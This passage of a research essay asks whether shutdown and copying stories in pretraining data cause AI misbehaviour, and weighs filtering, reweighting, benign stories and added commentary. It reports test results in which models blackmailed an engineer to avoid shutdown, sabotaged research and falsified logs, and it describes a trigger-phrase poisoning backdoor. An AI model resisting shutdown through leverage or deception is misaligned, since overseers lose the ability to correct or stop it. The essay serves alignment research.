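OpenAI's experiment differed from Tice and colleagues' in ways that might explain its weaker result. OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and didn't mix them with other text. Its researchers also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But the largest effects Tice and colleagues found before post-training came from about 500 million tokens added late, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The additional reasoning training and the more realistic tests seem more likely causes.

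### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials. In one version, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee plans to wipe it and that the employee is having an affair.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, gives two possible explanations for such behaviour. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have come from the pretrained model and post-training failed to discourage it. The company now thinks the second explanation is largely responsible. When its researchers ran a smaller version of their post-training, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the training had been rewarding it. In addition, almost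 all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chat, while the blackmail test let the model use tools and act on its own.

In a longer technical post, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of Claude. They think the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do next. Later training had associated good behaviour with a character called Claude, and a different name weakens that association.

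If expectations from pretraining cause the problem, new text should be able to change them. Anthropic trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values the company wants Claude to have. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In separate runs, the researchers compared models that had started with different training data, and the better-behaved models remained better behaved throughout reinforcement learning.

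Kutasov and colleagues report that training on only 14 million tokens of stories about aligned AIs significantly reduced misbehaviour. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to a set of other documents, and blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about difficult but ordinary conversations.

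By contrast, fiction failed in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, which used hundreds of millions of story tokens. Anthropic's stories described the AI character's reasons and emotions, and many showed it handling criticism or setting boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those features matter, or whether any set of stories about kind, ethical AIs would work. The models and tests also differed, so nobody yet knows why only Anthropic's stories worked.

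Another of their comparisons suggests that content can matter far more than quantity. Training on about 30 million tokens of conversations in which the model refused to misbehave, in scenarios very like the test, cut the misalignment rate from 22 to 15 percent. Responses that also explained the model's ethical reasoning brought it down to about 3 percent. A set of only 3 million tokens, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked about as well. These were chat transcripts rather than web pages, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a pretraining corpus, but passages of equal length may have unequal effects there too.

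#### How strong is the case against science fiction?

There is fairly good evidence that post-training failed to correct a tendency from pretraining, but much weaker evidence that science fiction created that tendency. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science-fiction stories. The Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) gives a firmer impression.

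Anthropic's experiments added good stories, but their success doesn't show what caused the blackmail. Stories about patient, honest AIs might reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from crime novels, news reports or general knowledge about how people get what they want. To test the role of science fiction, researchers would have to remove it from the corpus, train a new model and give it the same post-training. Anthropic gives no count of hostile or benign stories in its corpus, and it doesn't test shutdown stories separately from other text about AI.

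Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner might decide to resist shutdown without having learned this from a story about a machine. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasons that shutdown would end its ability to do so, and decides to use the affair as leverage. Such reasoning may not reflect what caused the choice, but it doesn't favour the story explanation over the planning explanation.

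### Why frequency is a poor measure of influence

The experiments don't support the simplest use of a count, which is to assume that twice as many hostile stories have twice the effect. When Tice and colleagues removed about 50 billion tokens from pretraining and midtraining together, misaligned answers fell by 14 percentage points. Adding about half a billion tokens of aligned documents at the end reduced them by 44 points. Misalignment rates also tended to settle early in midtraining, so the later documents may have added little.

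Poisoning experiments show that even a tiny share of a corpus can change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

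The poisoning result shows that a low prevalence is not enough to rule out an effect, but it does not establish that 250 hostile shutdown stories could make a model resist shutdown. The trigger phrase was rare and had only one meaning, so almost nothing else in the corpus taught the model a different response to it. Hostile shutdown stories, by contrast, compete with benign ones, with factual text about AI, and with everything the model has read about how characters respond to threats. Tice and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether a fixed amount of text can change a model's alignment.

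Training-data attribution, such as the influence-function analysis that ranked a HAL 9000 script first, could connect counts to behaviour more directly. But it ranks passages by their estimated effect on one output, so the highest-ranked passage may still account for little of the total effect. If a script had an influence score of 50 and 10,000 other passages scored 0.1 each, the script would rank first but contribute less than 5 percent of the combined influence.

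For shutdown stories, researchers would need to add up the influence of every story in a labelled sample. They would need a comparison group, such as factual articles about AI and human survival scenes, which may also teach self-preservation. The models that Tice and colleagues released are useful here because most of the differences between them come from the AI-related text in their training.

There is also some direct evidence that fiction affects what models write. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) compare a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. BERT is an early language model that fills in missing words. They report that the novels had a significant effect, especially on how the model generates characters. This supports the idea that models learn about characters from fiction. But the experiment changed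 a large share of the training text, and BERT can't act as an assistant or resist a shutdown.

### What this means for shutdown and copying stories

None of these experiments changed the amount of shutdown, memory-wipe or copying stories while keeping the rest of the text the same. The filter used by Tice and colleagues also removed many documents that weren't stories. Suppose shutdown stories made up 0.05 percent of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, the invented prevalence used earlier for general web text. They would contain 250 million tokens. Even if the blocklist caught every one of these stories, they would be only about half a percent of what it removed from pretraining. The improvement after filtering could have come almost entirely from removing other text.

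The synthetic documents are also too broad to answer the question. They cover deception, power-seeking, flattery and deliberate underperformance as well as attempts by an AI to preserve itself or its goals. The researchers could report each model's answers to the shutdown questions separately. That would show whether general text about AI changes those answers, though it wouldn't isolate the effect of shutdown stories.

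The blackmail tests provide the closest evidence on behaviour, because the model in them faces replacement or deletion. OpenAI and Anthropic both found less blackmail after training on documents about good AIs. Many of Anthropic's stories were about everyday conversations, so benign stories may make a model less likely to resist shutdown even if they don't mention it. This weakens the case for predicting behaviour from the ratio of hostile to benign shutdown stories, which leaves out text that might matter just as much, such as stories about an AI calmly accepting criticism.

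OpenAI found that misaligned documents also reduced blackmail, which makes the effect of hostile stories even harder to predict. Those documents often explain why the AI made its choice and discuss it as a safety problem. A fan's retelling of HAL's murders usually does neither, so it could have a worse effect than OpenAI's documents, or no measurable effect.

There is even less evidence on copying. The question about an AI designing its successor touches on whether the AI tries to preserve its values in another system, which is different from being duplicated or restored from a backup. A model might accept copying but resist deletion, or accept deletion once it has a backup, and a single misalignment score can't distinguish these responses.

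A direct test of shutdown stories would be fairly cheap with the late-training method of Tice and colleagues. Researchers could train separate versions of one finished pretrained model on hostile shutdown stories, benign shutdown stories, and stories of the same length about people, then compare how the versions respond to shutdown, copying and unrelated temptations. A final stage of a billion tokens is less than 0.2% of the original training, so at the same price per token it would cost under $100 per version before post-training and testing. Researchers could afford to repeat each version several times and vary the number of stories.

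This would measure the effect of a concentrated dose near the end of training. In a real corpus, the stories are scattered among billions of other documents, and the reversal after post-training in the Tice experiment shows that concentrated and scattered stories can have opposite effects. To measure the effect of scattered stories, researchers would have to remove them and retrain from scratch, at about $35,000 per model of this size.

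## Using the counts to decide on filtering or upsampling

Once developers have counted the shutdown stories in a corpus, their main options are to leave the text alone, filter the stories out, give some sources less weight, add benign text, or add context to the hostile stories. The count shows how much text each option would affect and what it would cost. Developers still need a training experiment to find out whether a change improves the model.

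### Matching the option to the count

Each option depends on a different part of the count, and some need much more accuracy than others.

| Option | When to prefer it | What the count has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Training on more hostile stories than the corpus could plausibly contain doesn't change behaviour | An upper limit on exposure to hostile stories |
| Filter | Removing the stories improves behaviour, and the other lost text matters little | Precision, and the number of stories missed, for each framing |
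| Reweight sources | A few sources supply most of the hostile stories | Prevalence and hostile share in each source |
| Add benign text | Benign stories improve behaviour | Hostile and benign tokens, to within a factor of about two |
| Add context | Comments on the stories improve behaviour, and the text is worth keeping | High recall for hostile stories, though precision can be low |

The developer should first name the behaviour to change, such as resisting an authorised shutdown, then work out the cost of each option at both ends of the count's error range. If the same option looks best at both ends, a more accurate count won't change the decision, and the money is better spent on a training experiment. If the best option differs between the two ends, the developer should next label more documents from the group that causes most of the uncertainty.

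### What filtering would remove

In the invented corpus of 100 million documents, the classifier flagged 2 million, and an estimated 120,000 of those contained a shutdown story. A developer who deleted everything flagged would remove nearly 16 documents without a shutdown story for each document with one. About 9,800 stories would remain because the classifier missed them.

| | Best estimate | Range |
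|---|---|---|
| Documents deleted per story removed | 17 | 13 to 22 |
| Stories left behind | 9,800 | 250 to 55,000 |
| Share of all stories left behind | 8% | 0.2% to 31% |

Filtering is wasteful anywhere in this range, but how much it would help is much less certain. It could remove nearly every story or miss almost a third. It is even less efficient if the developer only wants to remove hostile stories. If 60 percent of the flagged stories were hostile and the rest benign, the developer would delete about 28 documents per hostile story and lose 48,000 benign stories.

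A second classifier could check the flagged documents. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the others. The developer would delete about 146,000 documents, or 1.3 for every story removed. However, about 22,000 stories would remain in the corpus.

Another way to save text is to delete only the relevant passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to stop models from learning medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to biology. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text could have matched the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about a 7,000th of the computing power, and the document-filtered model's with about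 a 30th.

Deleting only the shutdown stories, instead of the whole documents that contain them, could also save a lot of text. The flagged documents in the invented corpus contain about 226 million story tokens. If those documents averaged 2,000 tokens each, deleting only the stories would remove less than 6 percent of their text. Rathi and Radford also tested a gentler method, which leaves the unwanted tokens visible to the model but doesn't train it to predict them, so the rest of a novel would still make sense after a shutdown scene.

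However, medical knowledge consists largely of facts that a model can't work out from other text, whereas resistance to shutdown may have sources other than stories about machines. Success at filtering out medical text is therefore only weak evidence that filtering out shutdown stories would reduce that resistance.

### The argument over filtering AI discourse

A broad filter also removes AI safety research, ordinary discussion of AI risk and fiction about other subjects. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably learned little about the considerations behind harmful AI behaviour. On personality tests before post-training, it scored higher than the ordinary model on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and its answers were therefore closer to chance.

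Tice and colleagues do not expect to recommend filtering AI discourse out of pretraining data. They worry that filtering would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, and so less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers and the public about the risks.

Their experiments also suggest that filtering adds little once the corpus contains aligned documents. The table shows how often models chose misaligned answers to the article questions after post-training.

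| When training included aligned documents | Ordinary corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Midtraining only | 24.2% | 20.4% |
| Final stage only | 15.2% | 11.9% |

Filtering helped slightly in two cases and hurt slightly in the third. Each result comes from a single training run, so all three differences could be due to chance.

Supporters of filtering expect the influence of AI characters in the training text to grow as models get better at recognising that they are AIs. They also worry about AI safety research because it contains so many descriptions of AIs deceiving people and seeking power. They think post-training may not fully remove what a model learned from such text, and that even a slight improvement would justify changing the data, since this costs little compared with training a frontier model.

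In terms of downsides, the case for adding text is much stronger than the case for filtering, because a filter also removes useful documents. In the Tice experiment, most of the filter's advantage disappeared after post-training. So on current evidence, the case for filtering all AI discourse is weak.

A narrower filter is easier to defend. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. They suggest that it may sometimes be best to add good examples, put existing text about misaligned AIs in context, and filter only especially harmful material. Most shutdown stories contain nothing as specific as a monitoring method, so they would be poor candidates for removal.

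### Giving some sources less weight

Reweighting doesn't require judging every document, but it is imprecise. In the earlier invented example, fan fiction made up 0.5 percent of the training tokens, and 2 percent of that fan fiction was shutdown stories. Halving the weight of fan fiction would remove 50 tokens of it for every token of shutdown story, and would reduce total exposure to shutdown stories from fan fiction and general web text by only a tenth.

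Reducing the weight of fan fiction could also make the remaining stories more hostile. Suppose 30 percent of the story tokens in fan fiction are hostile, compared with 67.5 percent on the general web, and fan fiction supplies a fifth of all story tokens. Hostile stories then make up 60 percent of the total. If the developer halves the weight of fan fiction, that share rises to about 63 percent. A developer therefore needs to know a source's mix of hostile and benign stories, as well as how common the stories are, before reweighting it.

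### How much benign text to add

Suppose shutdown stories make up 0.13 percent of the tokens in a 500-billion-token corpus, or 650 million tokens, matching their share of documents in the invented corpus. If 60 percent of those tokens are hostile and 40 percent benign, the corpus has 390 million hostile tokens and 260 million benign ones. Adding 130 million benign tokens, or 0.026 percent of the corpus, would make the amounts equal. Adding about 3.6 billion instead, or 0.73 percent, would give ten benign tokens for every hostile one.

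The table repeats the calculation using the earlier ranges for prevalence and hostile share.

| Prevalence | Hostile share | Tokens needed for equal amounts | Tokens needed for ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 53% | 30 million | 2.4 billion |
| 0.13% | 60% | 130 million | 3.6 billion |
| 0.18% | 67% | 306 million | 5.7 billion |

The amount of text needed to reach equal amounts varies by a factor of ten but never exceeds 0.07 percent of the corpus. A developer with that target could add 300 million tokens without getting a more precise count. A ten-to-one ratio requires between 0.5 and 1.1 percent of the corpus, so a better estimate could save billions of tokens. These ranges leave out the uncertainty from long novellas and missed benign stories, so the true amounts could fall outside them.

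No experiment shows that the ratio of hostile to benign stories is what matters. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with only 14 million tokens of stories about aligned AIs. Adding that many tokens to the invented corpus would move the ratio only from 1.5:1 to 1.4:1. They added the stories after pretraining, so the timing or content may have mattered much more than the ratio. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that models form internal representations of character traits early in pretraining, but does not identify which parts of the text produce them.

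Developers can also repeat existing benign stories. Reaching ten to one this way would mean training on each story 15 times, so the model might memorise particular stories instead of learning anything general. New stories would provide more variety, but they have to be good. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations about ethical dilemmas. When they left out the final step in preparing the conversations, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution better, the trained model's misalignment rate rose from about 1 to 19 percent.

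### Adding context to hostile stories

A developer could keep a hostile story and add a comment explaining what the machine did wrong. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested a general version of this idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They used a classifier to find harmful documents in 500 billion tokens of text, then had a language model write a first-person comment on each one, based on a written set of values. They also added comments to a similar amount of harmless text. About 10 percent of documents received a comment, but the comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55 percent to the training text.

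A 3-billion-parameter model trained with these comments from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than one trained on ordinary text. Filtering out the harmful documents produced no such improvement. The benefit on the dilemmas depended on post-training with responses written in a style similar to that of the comments.

Adding a comment to each flagged document would suit an imprecise classifier, because a false alarm would add an unnecessary comment instead of removing a whole document. Commenting on all 2 million flagged documents in the invented corpus would add about 106 million tokens, or roughly one token per document across the whole corpus.

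The placement of the comment matters for shutdown stories. Minder and colleagues inserted theirs at random points, and the language model that wrote them was given only the text before that point. A comment halfway through a story might praise a machine for accepting shutdown just before the reader learns that it has harmed someone. Placing the comment after the outcome would be safer. In tests on a smaller model, moving comments to the end of the document slightly improved answers to the dilemmas but clearly lowered scores on a test of the written values.

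In the same small-scale tests, comments on harmful documents alone worked less well than comments on both harmful and harmless ones, so developers should probably comment on harmless stories too. But the tests covered all kinds of harmful text, and nobody has tested whether comments on AI shutdown stories have the same effect.

### When to train a model instead of improving the count

If a labeller earns $20 an hour and reads one document a minute, labelling another 10,000 unflagged documents would cost about $3,300. It would probably lower the plausible maximum number of missed stories from 55,000 to about 35,000. For the same price, a developer could run more than 30 of the late-stage training experiments described earlier, which cost under $100 each, excluding post-training and testing. If the developer is considering adding benign stories and doesn't know whether they work, the experiments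 are a better use of the money.

Collecting more labels is worthwhile when the decision depends on missed stories, as it does for filtering. An experiment limited to late-stage training can't test filtering, because the model has already learned from the stories by then.

Minder and colleagues also warn that small experiments may underestimate the benefits of changing pretraining data. Their comments improved answers to the dilemmas by only about 2 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 18 points in the larger model. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective with scale.

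In OpenAI's experiment, aligned documents had a weaker effect in the larger model with more post-training, so a good result in a small model would justify a larger test but not an immediate change to a commercial model. A null result would be a good reason not to spend much more on counting, though it wouldn't prove that the stories have no effect at larger scale.

### Possible side effects

Added stories can easily become too cheerful. If every robot is delighted when someone deletes it, a model may learn only that robots talk this way in some children's stories. It might also learn to accept shutdown from anyone, including an intruder trying to disable a hospital's systems. A more useful story would show an AI checking that the order is legitimate, explaining any disagreement, and then stopping.

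Filtering could remove the text from which a model would learn why shutdown matters. People need to be able to stop an AI system because it may have a fault or a harmful goal that neither they nor the system has detected. A model trained without examples of such cases may treat an order to stop like any other interruption. Many of the aligned documents in the Tice experiment avoid this problem because they explain why the AI rejects a harmful action.

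Benign stories can also give a false picture of how real systems work. In fiction, copying often moves a single mind from one body to another. But a company can run many copies of a language model at once, and stopping one leaves the others running. The company may also keep the model's file after retiring the model from public use. A story that treats all these events as death, or promises that every AI will wake up again, could lead a model to make false claims about its own situation. Developers can clearly label the stories as fiction and add accurate nonfiction about shutdown and copying.

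Text about AI behaviour could also make a model better at recognising tests, and OpenAI warns that drawing attention to misalignment could make a model harder to monitor.

### Checks after the change

The developer should first count the stories again in a fresh sample of the final training mixture, because a filter can remove more of one framing than another. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends repeating evaluations and data experiments to guide filtering and upsampling. For each change, the developer should also train a comparison model on the same amount of unrelated text, since extra training alone can alter behaviour.

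Behaviour tests should cover shutdown, memory wipes and copying separately, and some should look nothing like the added stories. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to their blackmail tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training scenarios. Training on scenarios too similar to a test can therefore hide a problem without fixing it.

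Average scores can hide problems too. In OpenAI's tests of multi-step tasks, the version trained on aligned documents behaved best in the tests for log falsification and for collusion between AI agents, but worst when checking long documents. Developers should report each result separately and repeat the tests after all post-training is complete.

Changing how the questions refer to the AI is also worthwhile, because a model that accepts shutdown under its usual name might resist it when the prompt calls it something else. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model could answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

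Developers can check for test recognition by building tests from ordinary use. For one deception test, OpenAI removes identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations and has the model write a new final reply. A similar test could use real requests to stop a task or delete saved information. Developers can also look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may recognise one without writing this down.

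Finally, the model should answer factual questions about how companies stop, retire and copy AI systems, and explain why people need to be able to do so. General ability tests should cover reading and writing fiction, since filtering removes some of the text a model learns these skills from. If a filtered model resists shutdown less often but can no longer summarise *2001* or explain a safety paper, the developer can try restoring the deleted text with comments added.
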